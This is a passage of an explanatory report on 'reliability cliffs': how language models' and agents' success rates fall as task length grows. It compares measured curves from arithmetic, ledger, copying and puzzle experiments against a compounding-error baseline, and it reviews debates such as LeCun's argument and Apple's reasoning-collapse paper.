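# Reliability cliffs and abrupt degradation as task length grows in language models

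## What is a reliability cliff, and what would compounding errors alone predict?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model uses its context, meaning the instructions it received and everything it has written so far, to compute how likely each possible next token is. The model works as an agent when software runs the commands it writes and adds the results to the context. It can then take a series of actions, such as searching a database, editing a program or changing an airline booking.

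Language models and agents complete short tasks more often than long ones, but how the success rate falls with length is less settled. If every step carries the same small risk of a mistake, the success rate falls gradually and predictably as the number of steps grows. A reliability cliff is a steeper fall, in which a model that almost always completes tasks of one length almost always fails at tasks only a few times longer. The difference matters when someone tests a model on short tasks and then gives it a long one, because the short tests give some warning of a gradual decline but may give none of a cliff.

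### Length and the success curve

Researchers measure task length in at least three ways. Some count dependent steps, which are operations whose results later operations rely on, such as moves in a puzzle, additions to a running total, or calls to a tool. Others count tokens. Others use the time a skilled human needs for the same task, and define an agent's time horizon as the length, in human time, of tasks it completes with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%.

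A task can be long in one of these units and short in another, so a figure for task length means little without its unit. In *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu criticise the field for conflating the number of steps a task needs with the number of tokens a model can attend to. A scaffold (the software around a model that gives it tools, memory, retries and checks) can summarise old work as it goes, so a model with a short context can work through a task of very many steps. Similarly, rote calculation that would take a person days may take a machine seconds.

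A success curve plots the probability that a model completes a task against the task's length. We can judge whether a curve is surprisingly steep only if we have some idea of what shape to expect.

### The geometric baseline

Suppose a task has n dependent steps and a single wrong step ruins the result. Suppose also that the model gets each step right with probability p, given that all the earlier ones were right. The chance of getting through two steps is then p times p, and the chance of getting through all n is

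S(n) = pⁿ

This is the geometric baseline. To find the length at which success has dropped to some level s, set pⁿ equal to s and take logarithms of both sides. That gives n ln(p) = ln(s), and so

n = ln(s) / ln(p)

When the per-step error rate 1 − p is small, ln(p) is close to −(1 − p), so the length is about −ln(s) divided by the error rate. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) derive the same formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* as a starting point for experiments on repeated simple operations.

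A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 100-step task 37% of the time. Its success rate falls below 50% at 69 steps. With 99.9% accuracy per step, that happens at 693 steps.

| Right per step | Steps at 90% success | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 10% success | Success over 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 7 | 22 | 0.003% |
| 99% | 10 | 69 | 229 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 105 | 693 | 2,301 | 90% |
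| 99.99% | 1,054 | 6,931 | 23,025 | 99% |

Cutting the per-step error rate by a factor of ten makes every length about ten times longer. Sinha and colleagues draw the optimistic conclusion that small gains in per-step accuracy can keep doubling the 50% length. For that length to grow from 1 step to 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64, per-step accuracy has to rise from 50% to 71%, 84%, 92%, 96%, 98% and 99%. The last doubling requires a gain of about one percentage point, so on a test of single steps, progress would seem to have nearly stopped.

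The formula assumes that the first error is fatal, so the model never repairs anything, and that the chance of getting a step right, given no errors so far, is the same at every step. The second assumption is usually stated as "errors are independent", which is stronger than necessary. If the first error is fatal, the probability of success is always the product of these conditional chances, by the chain rule of probability, even when errors are correlated. Showing that errors are correlated is therefore not enough to show that the success curve departs from the baseline. That requires showing that the risk of a first error changes from step to step, or that models recover from errors.

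### Hazard rate and half-life

The hazard rate is the risk of failing in the next unit of task length, given no failure so far. The term comes from survival analysis, the statistics of how long patients live and machine parts last. If the hazard rate is constant, the success rate falls exponentially with length, which is the geometric baseline with length treated as continuous. The half-life is the length over which the success rate halves. With a 1% error rate per step, it is 69 steps, whether the model is just starting or has already completed a thousand steps without an error.

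Toby Ord applied the vocabulary of hazard rates and half-lives to AI agents in Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), which suggests that a constant hazard rate roughly fits one collection of mostly software tasks when length is measured in human time. Under a constant hazard rate, doubling a task's length squares the probability of success. In the essay's example, an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has only a 25% chance of completing two days' work, because it has to succeed on both days.

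Under a constant hazard rate, dividing a task into smaller parts also doesn't change its overall risk. One 60-minute task is exactly as risky as six 10-minute tasks in a row that must all succeed. The ratios between task lengths at different success rates are also fixed. The length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time is ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or about 0.32, times the length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. The 99% length is about a seventieth of the 50% length.

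### When a fall counts as a cliff

Because these proportions are fixed, we can test a success curve by dividing the task length at which success is 10% by the length at which it is 90%. Under the geometric baseline, this 90-to-10 ratio is ln(0.1)/ln(0.9), or about 22, whatever the per-step error rate. The table above shows the same ratio, to within rounding, for poor and excellent models. From here on, "reliability cliff" means a curve with a ratio clearly below 22, which falls faster than compounding errors at a constant rate can explain. This measure is the report's own and does not come from the literature.

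If the hazard rate grows in proportion to the number of steps already taken, success falls as exp(−an²) for some constant a, and the ratio is the square root of 22, or about 4.7. If a model works perfectly until its context is full and then fails every time, the ratio is 1. Ratios above 22 arise when the hazard rate falls as the task goes on.

The measure requires a curve that starts above 90% and an experiment that follows it down to 10%, and many published curves meet neither condition. It also requires many trials. If a model succeeds in 18 of 20 attempts, its measured success rate is 90%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 68% to 99%, and the corresponding task length is just as uncertain.

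### The same curve on different axes

Plot the baseline with steps on an ordinary linear axis and nothing about it looks like a cliff. The curve is steepest at the very beginning and then flattens into a long tail. Plot it with steps on a logarithmic axis, where each tick is ten times the last, and the picture changes: success stays near 100% for a while, plunges, and levels out near zero. As the Forethought essay points out, exponential decay on a logarithmic length axis looks like a sigmoid, the S-shaped curve that people associate with thresholds. (Put the logarithm on the vertical axis instead, with linear steps, and the whole thing becomes a straight line.)

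Puzzle size is a more treacherous axis. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for d disks takes 2ᵈ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the work. Here is what the plain geometric baseline predicts for a model that gets 99.9% of moves right:

| Disks | Moves | Predicted success |
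|---|---|---|
| 6 | 63 | 94% |
| 7 | 127 | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% |
| 9 | 511 | 60% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
| 11 | 2,047 | 13% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% |

Performance appears to collapse as disks are added, with the model nearly reliable at six disks and almost always failing at twelve. The 90-to-10 ratio is about 1.7 when measured in disks but 22 when measured in moves, as it must be when the error rate per move is constant, which is how every number in the table was generated. Sudden failure at some puzzle size is therefore evidence of a cliff only if it is still sudden when size is converted into dependent steps. The conversion assumes that each move is about as hard as the last, which may well be false for a real model, and in that case the finding is that difficulty changes from move to move.

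### All-or-nothing scoring

How an experimenter scores the answers matters as much as how the results are plotted. The best-known dispute about this was mainly about model size and only secondarily about task length. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues collected abilities that were absent in small models and seemed to appear suddenly in large ones. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that much of the suddenness came from the scoring.

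Their reasoning uses the geometric baseline. Suppose an answer is L tokens long and the chance of getting each token right is p. Under exact matching, where any wrong token means a score of zero, accuracy is about pᴸ. Under token edit distance, which counts the tokens that need changing, the expected number of errors is about L(1 − p), which is linear in p. If p rises from 50% to 70% to 90% on a five-token answer, the expected number of wrong tokens falls evenly, from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5, while exact-match accuracy rises by more at each step, from 3% to 17% to 59%.

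Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on four GPT-3 family models, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. On longer answers, exact-match accuracy jumped with model size, but when they rescored the same outputs by edit distance, the improvement looked smooth. When they ran many more test problems, small models that had seemed to score zero scored slightly above chance. Most relevant to task length, accuracy fell roughly geometrically as the answer got longer. They note in a footnote that token errors are not actually independent, but that the independence approximation still matches the observed pattern.

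Before that reply, Wei and colleagues had already shown three tasks on which the jump appeared under every available metric, including ones that give partial credit. In *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) add that edit distance is a strange way to grade arithmetic, because a model that answers 2724 when the sum is 9724 has made a single-token error but is off by 7,000. They also object that one of the smooth-looking plots has a logarithmic vertical axis, which makes a rise from under 10% to nearly 100% look small. Scoring therefore accounts for much of the sharpness in those early results, but probably not all of it.

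Partial credit can raise a model's score on a long task even though its error rate stays the same. Under all-or-nothing scoring, the model with a 1% per-step error rate succeeds on a 100-step task 37% of the time. If the score is instead the share of steps done correctly, the result depends on how errors affect other steps. If an error leaves the other steps untouched, the expected score is 99% at any task length. If the first error spoils every step after it, the expected score at 100 steps is 63%.

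The appropriate score depends on the task. Someone who asks for a hundred translated sentences can use ninety-nine good ones, but a proof with one false step is invalid. The geometric baseline already assumes all-or-nothing scoring. Such scoring can make a decline look more dramatic than it would under partial credit, but if every step has the same error rate, it cannot by itself push the 90-to-10 ratio below 22.

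### LeCun's argument and the replies

The best-known use of the baseline is an argument that current kinds of language models cannot work, which Yann LeCun presented on a slide in a Harvard lecture in March 2024, *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024). If each token has probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which shrinks exponentially as n grows. LeCun concludes that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)". With an error rate of 1% per token, the half-life would be about 70 tokens, or a short paragraph; at 0.1%, it would be about 700.

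In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, an interview from the same month, LeCun calls the independence of errors "a very strong assumption", then uses it to conclude that the probability of a correct answer falls exponentially with length.

The shortest rebuttal appeared in the discussion under the post *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”*. Models that reason in writing before they answer sometimes write a wrong result and then correct it. The probability of ending up wrong rises with the mistake and falls with the correction, so it does not always increase with length. A defender of LeCun in the same thread gave a stronger version of his concern, arguing that a model trained to imitate human text has seen few examples of its own kind of mistake. Once it has written that a chess queen is gone when she is still on the board, it continues as if that were true,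 and its output moves further from anything in its training data. On this view the remedy is training on mistakes followed by corrections, but the defender doubted that anyone could gather enough examples.

One disagreement is about recovery. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, contrasts LeCun's formula with a process that has two states, on track and off track, and some chance of getting back on track. Say the model goes off track with probability 1% per step and returns with probability 10% per step. In the long run it is on track 0.10/(0.01 + 0.10) of the time, or 91%, so the chance of success at the end of the task levels off at 91% as the task gets longer. Without recovery, the same 1% error rate gives the model about a 1 in 23,000 chance of staying on track for 1,000 steps. Miranda proposes testing which formula better describes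 models paired with a verifier, a program that checks each step and lets the model try again, but the post reports no measurements yet.

Another objection is that fatal errors can occur only at some tokens. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) divides tokens into a few key ones, where the model commits to a fact or a logical move, and a large remainder that grammar and the preceding text nearly determine. If there are k key tokens, the probability of success is roughly the probability of getting one of them right, raised to the power k. The total number of tokens, n, then matters mainly through its effect on k. If k grows like the logarithm of n, the probability of success decays as a power of n, which is far slower than exponential decay, and if k stops growing, the probability stops falling.

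The idea is plausible, but the evidence for it is limited. Arbuzov and colleagues rely on a measurement that about 9% of tokens in natural text depend strongly on distant context. At that share, a 1,000-token answer would have 90 key tokens. With a 1% error rate on each, the model would succeed 40% of the time, compared with 0.004% if all 1,000 tokens carried that risk. Success would still decay exponentially, because with a fixed 9% share the number of key tokens grows in proportion to the length of the text. For success to decline more slowly than that, the share must shrink as the text gets longer, which Arbuzov and colleagues propose as a hypothesis. They also acknowledge that nobody has yet measured all the quantities in their model on a single benchmark.

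Dependence between errors can hurt performance as well as help it. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) sketches a model in which each past error slightly raises the risk of the next, so that the error probability at step t is about q(1 + c)ᵗ⁻¹, where q is the error rate with no earlier errors and c is the strength of the effect. For illustration, if q is 1% and c is 0.02, the risk per step reaches 7% by step 100. Sinha and colleagues call this tendency self-conditioning. It lowers success only on tasks where a model could otherwise have recovered from its errors. If the first error is fatal, self-conditioning cannot change the success curve, because the task has already failed by the time the effect begins.

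Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, tries to give a general account of when errors accumulate, based on how the tokens of the correct output depend on one another. The paper proves an upper bound on the accumulated error when dependence is short-range, as in its example of code, and a lower bound when distant parts of the text all constrain each other, as in free-form writing. It also proves that occasional correction by a perfect checker reduces the error. These theorems apply to an idealised setting, and real checkers are not perfect.

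LeCun's argument has not held up as a prediction about tokens, since models routinely write coherent text many times longer than 700 tokens. LeCun also seems to rely on it less now. When James Manyika asked him about the limitations of language models in a published conversation, *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he named three, none of them compounding error: the difficulty of predicting noisy physical data in full detail, the lack of a world model for planning, and the endless supply of questions that training has not covered. But the algebra is sound for any process that meets its assumptions, and a long chain of consequential, unchecked steps might meet them rather well, so the baseline is still worth testing with steps in place of tokens.

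### Repeated attempts: pass@k and pass^k

Models with the same average success rate can be unreliable in very different ways, which two measures help to distinguish. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. It suits work like programming against a set of tests, where the user can throw away the failures. Pass^k (pronounced "pass hat k") is the probability that all k attempts succeed, which is closer to what a company wants from an agent that handles the same kind of request all day.

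*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k along with a test in which agents deal with simulated customers of a shop and an airline. The paper estimates pass^k and pass@k for each task from n recorded attempts, c of them successful, then averages over tasks. Pass^k is the number of ways to choose k attempts from the c successes, divided by the number of ways to choose k from all n. Pass@k is one minus the chance that k attempts drawn from the n are all failures. With 6 successes in 10 attempts and k = 2, pass^2 is 15/45, or 33%, and pass@2 is 1 − 6/45, or 87%.

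In the shop, GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, succeeded in about 61% of single attempts. Its pass^8 was about 25%, which is bad for customer service. If every task had the same 61% chance of success, all eight attempts would succeed only 0.61⁸ of the time, or 2%. The measured figure is more than ten times higher because the tasks differ in difficulty. The agent succeeds nearly every time on some of them, and these keep the average up as k grows. If it always solved 61% of the tasks and never solved the rest, pass^8 and pass@8 would both be 61%, and trying again would not help. GPT-4o fell between these extremes, failing persistently on some requests and only occasionally on others.

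## How many times can a model repeat a simple step before it fails?

The cleanest test of the geometric baseline gives a model one easy operation and varies only the number of repetitions. Sinha and colleagues built such a test by having the model keep a running total. The prompt contains a dictionary that pairs each of 100 common five-letter words with a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn the experimenter sends one word, and the model looks up its number, adds it to the total and replies with the new total.

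A model that fails at a long puzzle might have chosen a bad plan, lacked some knowledge, or made a mistake while carrying out a good plan. This task gives the model both the plan (the words) and the knowledge (the dictionary), so it can fail only by making mistakes in execution.

The main experiment used seven open models: Alibaba's Qwen3 with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), and Google's Gemma 3 with 4, 12 and 27 billion. Each model went through 100 sequences and had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest got the first turn right almost every time. But even the best model, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its sequences.

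That is faster than the first turn would suggest, since at a constant 99% accuracy per turn it would take 69 turns. Dropping below 50% by turn 15 would require a constant error rate of about 4.5% per turn, which is hard to reconcile with a near-perfect first turn. Sinha and colleagues also found that accuracy on individual turns declined as the sequences went on. They do not report the lengths at which each model reached 90% and 10% success, so we cannot compute a 90-to-10 ratio.

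The models did each half of the step almost perfectly on its own, whether looking up numbers or adding two numbers with no total to remember. When they received the numbers directly and kept a running total, their accuracy fell slowly. It fell fastest when they had to look up the numbers and keep the total at the same time.

Larger models lasted more turns in both families, and the gains showed no sign of tapering off. Extra knowledge can't be the reason, since the prompt supplies all the knowledge the task needs. One possibility is that large networks contain redundant circuits whose errors partly cancel. But when Sinha and colleagues imitated this redundancy by taking a majority vote over many answers from a smaller model, performance improved very little.

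### Planting errors in the history

Accuracy on later turns could fall because the context is longer, or because it contains the model's own mistakes. To separate the two causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier replies with artificial ones in the same format, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy on turn 100. They scored whether the model correctly updated the previous total, so inheriting a wrong total did not count as a new mistake.

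The models did worse on turn 100 than on turn 1 even with a fully correct history, which is an effect of length. Accuracy on turn 100 fell further as the share of errors planted in the history rose, which is evidence for self-conditioning. A model may continue a page of wrong sums with another wrong sum, possibly because it was trained to predict plausible text.

Increasing model size fixed the loss of accuracy over long, error-free histories, but not the loss caused by earlier errors. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, all with more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect on turn 100 when the history was clean, but their accuracy dropped steadily as more errors were planted in it.

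The clean-history result matters most for the shape of the success curve, because self-conditioning cannot cause a first error. The near-perfect scores of the three largest models suggest that their risk of a *first* error hardly rises over 100 turns of this task, as the geometric baseline assumes. Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in more realistic tasks. They read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that something similar had happened in roughly 20% of the failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (simulated household chores). These estimates are rough because it is often debatable which step was wrong in such tasks.

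### Reasoning before answering

Reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, trains some models to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. With this "thinking" mode switched on, the Qwen3 models stopped self-conditioning. Their accuracy on turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. The training may have made the models less likely to continue the pattern of the earlier text. Another possible cause is that the software deletes the reasoning from previous turns, so the model works on each turn afresh.

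Simply asking for step-by-step reasoning did not have this effect on the Gemma models. When models were told to recheck their earlier totals, Gemma improved at first but then ran out of context, and Qwen made new errors while checking. Cutting the history down to the last few turns did help, but this method suits the task unusually well because the latest total contains everything the model needs from earlier turns.

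Reasoning also increased how much a model could do in a single turn. Sinha and colleagues sent many words at once and searched for the longest list each model could sum correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even very large models could handle no more than six words. DeepSeek-V3 could not handle four, while DeepSeek-R1, the version trained to reason, handled more than 100. Among the leading models of 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120 steps, Grok 4 reached 384, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176.

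If the error rate were constant, GPT-5's result would imply about one error in 9,750 steps, and Gemini's about one in 540. A single point on a curve cannot show whether the rate is constant. Adding a list of numbers also may not require a chain of dependent steps, since a network could in principle add many of them in parallel. Sinha and colleagues therefore repeated the test with products of 2×2 matrices, which are believed to be harder to compute in parallel. Without reasoning, the models could not multiply even two matrices, and with reasoning they again did far better.

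### Nineteen curves steeper than the baseline

To see a cliff, we need success rates at many lengths. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (Hou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) measured them on three tasks of adjustable length N. In the first, the model replaces each of N letters with the next letter of the alphabet. In the second, it adds two N-digit numbers. In the third, it multiplies two strings of N Pauli operators, which are small matrices from quantum mechanics with a short multiplication table, and keeps track of an overall factor such as −1. The models had no calculator or other tools. Each prompt contained ten problems, and most lengths were tested on about 100 problems.

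An answer counted only if every position was right. The table gives the length at which the fitted success rate was 50%.

| Model | Letters (13-letter alphabet) | Digits in addition | Pauli operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 167 | – | – |
| Grok 4 | 55 | 73 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21 | 344 | 89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16 | 244 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 | 79 | 32 |

The ranking of the models changes from task to task, and shifting letters is much harder for some of them than adding digits. The 50% length ranged from 7 to 344 across all 19 combinations of model and task, which include other alphabet sizes and a version of the Pauli task that ignores the overall factor.

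Hou and colleagues describe these curves with the formula

S(N) = exp(−β₀ N αᴺ⁻¹)

where β₀ is a basic error rate and α is the factor by which the effective error rate grows with each added position. If α is 1, the formula reduces to the geometric baseline. The fitted values lay between 1.003 and 1.10, which looks harmless until one raises it to the power of a hundred or so. The baseline fitted clearly worse on all 19 curves. Three other formulas for a steep fall did about as well as this one, so the steepness is well established but its exact mathematical form is not.

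The 90-to-10 ratio follows from the fits. Measure length as a multiple x of the 50% length N₅₀, and write s for N₅₀ ln(α). The formula becomes

S = exp(−ln(2) · x · eˢ⁽ˣ⁻¹⁾)

Setting S to 0.9 and then to 0.1 and solving for x gives the two lengths. The fitted values of s ran from 0.21 to 2.15, giving ratios from about 14 down to about 3. All are below the baseline's 22, so all 19 curves count as reliability cliffs, though some are much gentler than others. The distance between the 80% and 20% lengths, divided by the 50% length, is a second measure that does not depend on the choice of formula. It is 2.0 for the baseline and was between 0.61 and 1.55 in the experiments.

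The success rates alone don't support Hou and colleagues' inference that errors at different positions must influence one another. The model receives the whole problem before it starts, so it might make independent errors at a higher rate throughout a longer problem, which would produce an equally steep curve. Distinguishing these cases requires knowing where in the answer the errors occur.

Their explanation borrows from the physics of spin glasses, which are magnets with disordered interactions. Position i of the answer gets a variable sᵢ, equal to +1 if the position is correct and −1 if it is wrong. Each pattern of right and wrong positions has an energy

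E = −h Σᵢ sᵢ − Σᵢ<ⱼ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ

and a probability proportional to e⁻ᴱ. The field h pulls every position towards being correct. The couplings Jᵢⱼ are random numbers with mean zero and standard deviation J₀, which make some pairs of positions tend to agree and others tend to differ. Without couplings, each position is correct with probability 1/(1 + e⁻²ʰ), independently of the rest, and we are back at the geometric baseline. Weak couplings add a penalty to the logarithm of the success rate:

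−(J₀²/4) · N(N − 1) · (1 − tanh⁴h)

The number of pairs grows with the square of N, so this penalty eventually exceeds the ordinary loss from compounding errors. For example, when h is 2.5, each position would be right 99.3% of the time on its own, and success would fall to 50% at 103 positions. When J₀ is 0.5, success falls to 50% with fewer than 10 positions.

The cliff depends on the assumption that the coupling between two positions stays equally strong as the answer gets longer. In the standard spin-glass model, couplings weaken as the system grows, and Hou and colleagues show that their cliff disappears with this weakening. They call their choice "motivated by the all-to-all structure of attention but not derived from it", where attention is the mechanism a language model uses to draw on earlier tokens. Their model therefore shows that strong interference would be enough to cause a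 cliff if it didn't weaken with length, but it gives no evidence that language models contain such interference. The cliffs it produces are also sharper than most measured ones.

Dividing the work is a more direct check, because it would make no difference under the geometric baseline. Hou and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro solve Pauli problems in parts and then join the results. Its 50% length rose from about 80 to 136 with two parts and to 155 with three. Gemini 2.5 Flash benefited less on the full task because it often made mistakes when joining correct parts. It joined two correctly 82% of the time and three 76% of the time.

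### Where a long answer goes wrong

In *Instruction Capacity*, Kutomanov (2026) recorded where failures occurred as well as how many there were, but only for GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The model had to copy out a list of random nouns while applying rules such as "replace every *lake* with *stone*". The lists had between 20 and 10,240 words, and there were between 1 and 256 rules. The model's instruction capacity, meaning the number of rules it could handle while getting 95% of replacements right, was about 37 or 38 for sparse replacements at the beginning of a short list, and 18 or 19 when every word needed replacing.

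Length affected a different kind of failure, in which the model lost its place in the text and skipped, merged or added lines, or stopped before the end. This happened in 34% of the 2,958 requests. Each doubling of the text multiplied the odds of this failure (the chance that it happened divided by the chance that it didn't) by about 11, which means the odds grew as the length to the power 3.5. If every line carried the same small risk, doubling the text would only about double the odds while they were low. The number of rules made no difference once length and the share of words to replace were fixed.

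This is also a cliff, with a 90-to-10 ratio of about 3.6. For the chance of keeping the text to fall from 90% to 10%, the odds of losing it must rise from 1/9 to 9, a factor of 81. The odds rise by a factor of 11 with each doubling, so this takes 1.83 doublings, and 2 to the power 1.83 is about 3.6. The ratio holds for a fixed share of words to replace, but changing that share shifts the whole curve. By the fitted formula, the model loses its place half the time at around 190 words if every word needs replacing, and at around 3,900 words if one distinct word in sixteen does.

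Among the requests that failed, the chance that the model had already lost its place began to climb after about the 40th word. That chance depended on how far the model had got, both in words and as a share of the text. Total length added little beyond that, though the test for an extra effect was borderline (p = 0.053). The risk of this failure therefore seems to rise as the model writes. Kutomanov suggests, but did not test, that the model finds its place by matching the last few words it wrote against the original, and that each replaced word breaks the match.

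### An average that falls too slowly

Not every experiment finds a fall steeper than the baseline. *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (Panda, Kadasi and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open models on arithmetic procedures of 5 to 95 steps. A procedure starts from two numbers, and each step adds, subtracts, multiplies or divides values from earlier steps. The prompt gives every step, and the model returns the final value. Average accuracy fell from 63% at 5 steps to 20% at 95.

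Under the geometric baseline, 63% over 5 steps means about 91% per step, so accuracy would fall to 20% by step 17 and about 0.02% by step 95. The measured decline is far slower, but the average mixes strong models with weak ones and easy operations with hard ones. Such a mixture has a long tail even if each part follows the baseline exactly. Suppose one model gets 99% of steps right and another gets 80%. Their average is 64% at 5 steps and 19% at 95, almost the same as the published figures, and by step 95 all the remaining successes come from the stronger model. It is therefore impossible to tell from the average whether any single model has a cliff. The average also has no 90-to-10 ratio, because it starts at 63%.

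Some steps are harder than others. Accuracy was about 35 points higher on addition and subtraction than on multiplication and division, and repeated multiplication can produce numbers with more than 190 digits. Accuracy also dropped by about 24 points when steps could use values from up to seven steps back instead of only the most recent one. Some of the accuracy lost on long procedures had little to do with arithmetic errors. As procedures grew from 5 to 95 steps, the share of outputs containing a readable answer fell by about 25 points, and models more often wrote out fewer steps than the procedure contained. Models almost never followed a wrong final answer with a correct one.

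### Which part of the step fails first

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) followed one model, Qwen3-8B with thinking turned off, through 400 entries of a ledger and scored each part of the work separately. For every entry, the model had to write the entry's number in the sequence, copy a short code and add two integers. If the code had appeared before, the model had to flag a duplicate instead. Serval ran 20 of these ledgers on each of two machines.

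The count was never wrong in 8,000 steps on either machine. Copying and adding went wrong on roughly 0.4% of steps, with no clear rise, which is consistent with the geometric baseline. The risk of a first mistake about duplicates was 0.19% per step before step 200 and 1.1% after it. If we treat these as two constant rates, the chance of having made no mistake about duplicates falls to 90% at about step 55 and to 10% at about step 375, a 90-to-10 ratio of roughly 7.

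That cliff occurs at least partly because the task gets harder. The model often missed duplicates of codes from 150 or 300 steps earlier, which could appear only late in the ledger. It did no worse after step 200 than before on duplicates of codes from 5 or 40 steps earlier. It also flagged new codes as duplicates 39 times after step 200, compared with once before, perhaps because it had more codes to confuse them with.

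When Serval inserted a block of irrelevant text before each entry, the previously perfect count went wrong in all 20 ledgers on both machines, while errors in copying and adding did not noticeably increase. On one machine, the first miscount came at a median of step 114. The average risk was 0.7% per step, which under the baseline would put the median near step 98, so there is no sign of a cliff, although 20 ledgers are too few to rule one out. When the block instead listed the codes seen so far, mistakes about duplicates fell to about a quarter, but the median first miscount came earlier, at step 18.

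Serval then planted an error, as Sinha and colleagues had done, by adding 10 to the count in one of the model's own replies. In all 20 ledgers, the model kept counting from the wrong number. This differs from self-conditioning because the model still added 1 correctly each time. Scoring only the latest update would therefore show no errors, even though every count after the planted one was wrong by 10.

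Stating the correct count before every entry brought the model back to the right count within one or two steps. It also prevented miscounts despite the irrelevant text. Over 200 steps, the model miscounted in none of 20 ledgers with the reminder, 15 without it, and 19 with meaningless text of the same length instead. A single reminder just after the first miscount was much less reliable. Of the 15 ledgers that needed one, five never recovered and four recovered for a while before going wrong again. The reminders came from the experimenter's program, which always had the correct count, and a deployed agent would need an equally reliable record.

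## Do reasoning models collapse past a certain puzzle size?

Unlike the running-total task, a puzzle requires the solver to choose the steps as well as carry them out. A plot of accuracy against puzzle size looks the same whether a model has no method or knows the method but makes mistakes carrying it out. Much of the dispute over "reasoning collapse" is about which of these explains the results.

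### Multiplication and logic grids

In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on three kinds of problem with adjustable size. The models had to multiply numbers, solve logic grids by working out from clues who lives in which house and keeps which pet, and pick numbers from a list to get the largest possible sum without picking two adjacent numbers. Accuracy fell from nearly perfect on the smallest problems to about zero on the largest. GPT-4 got only 59% of three-digit by three-digit multiplications right.

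Dziri and colleagues trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It became almost perfect at the sizes it had trained on but still did very badly on larger ones. Training on solutions with every intermediate step written out led to the same result.

They proposed that the models might match fragments of calculations seen in training without learning the general procedure, and that early mistakes might make later steps wrong. The training experiment mainly supports the first explanation, because a steady error rate would not produce a sharp drop exactly where the training problems end. But none of these models had the reinforcement learning that later taught models to reason at length before answering.

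### Apple's four puzzles

In June 2025, a group at Apple asked whether reasoning models had overcome this limit. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used four puzzles:

- The Tower of Hanoi, which takes at least 2ᴺ − 1 moves with N disks.
- Checker Jumping, in which N red and N blue checkers swap sides along a line with one empty space. They can slide or jump but never go backwards, and the swap takes (N + 1)² − 1 moves.
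- River Crossing, in which N actors and their N agents share a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- Blocks World, in which the solver rearranges stacks of blocks into a target pattern.

The main comparison was between reasoning models and their ordinary counterparts: Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3. Some tests also included OpenAI's o3-mini. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, without tools, and the Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens. A simulator then played through the moves, and an attempt failed if any move was illegal.

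Shojaee and colleagues describe three regimes. On small puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium puzzles, the reasoning models did better. On large puzzles, the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero, though the reasoning models reached that point at somewhat larger sizes.

As the puzzles grew, the models at first wrote more reasoning before answering, but close to the size where accuracy collapsed they began to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left. This drop was strongest in o3-mini and weaker in Claude. On easy puzzles, Claude often found the right solution early and then went on exploring wrong ones. On medium puzzles, it tended to find the right solution late. On the hardest puzzles, Claude never found the right solution and often stuck to an early wrong attempt.

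Shojaee and colleagues concluded that these models lack "generalizable reasoning capabilities beyond certain complexity thresholds". The paper drew wide press coverage and several rebuttals within weeks.

### Were the answers too long to write out?

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), written mostly by Anthropic's Claude Opus, was the best-known rebuttal. Its first objection is that the longer solutions don't fit within the token limit. A move takes about 10 tokens to write, so a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for about 6,400 moves, which is enough for 12 disks (4,095 moves) but not for 13 (8,191).

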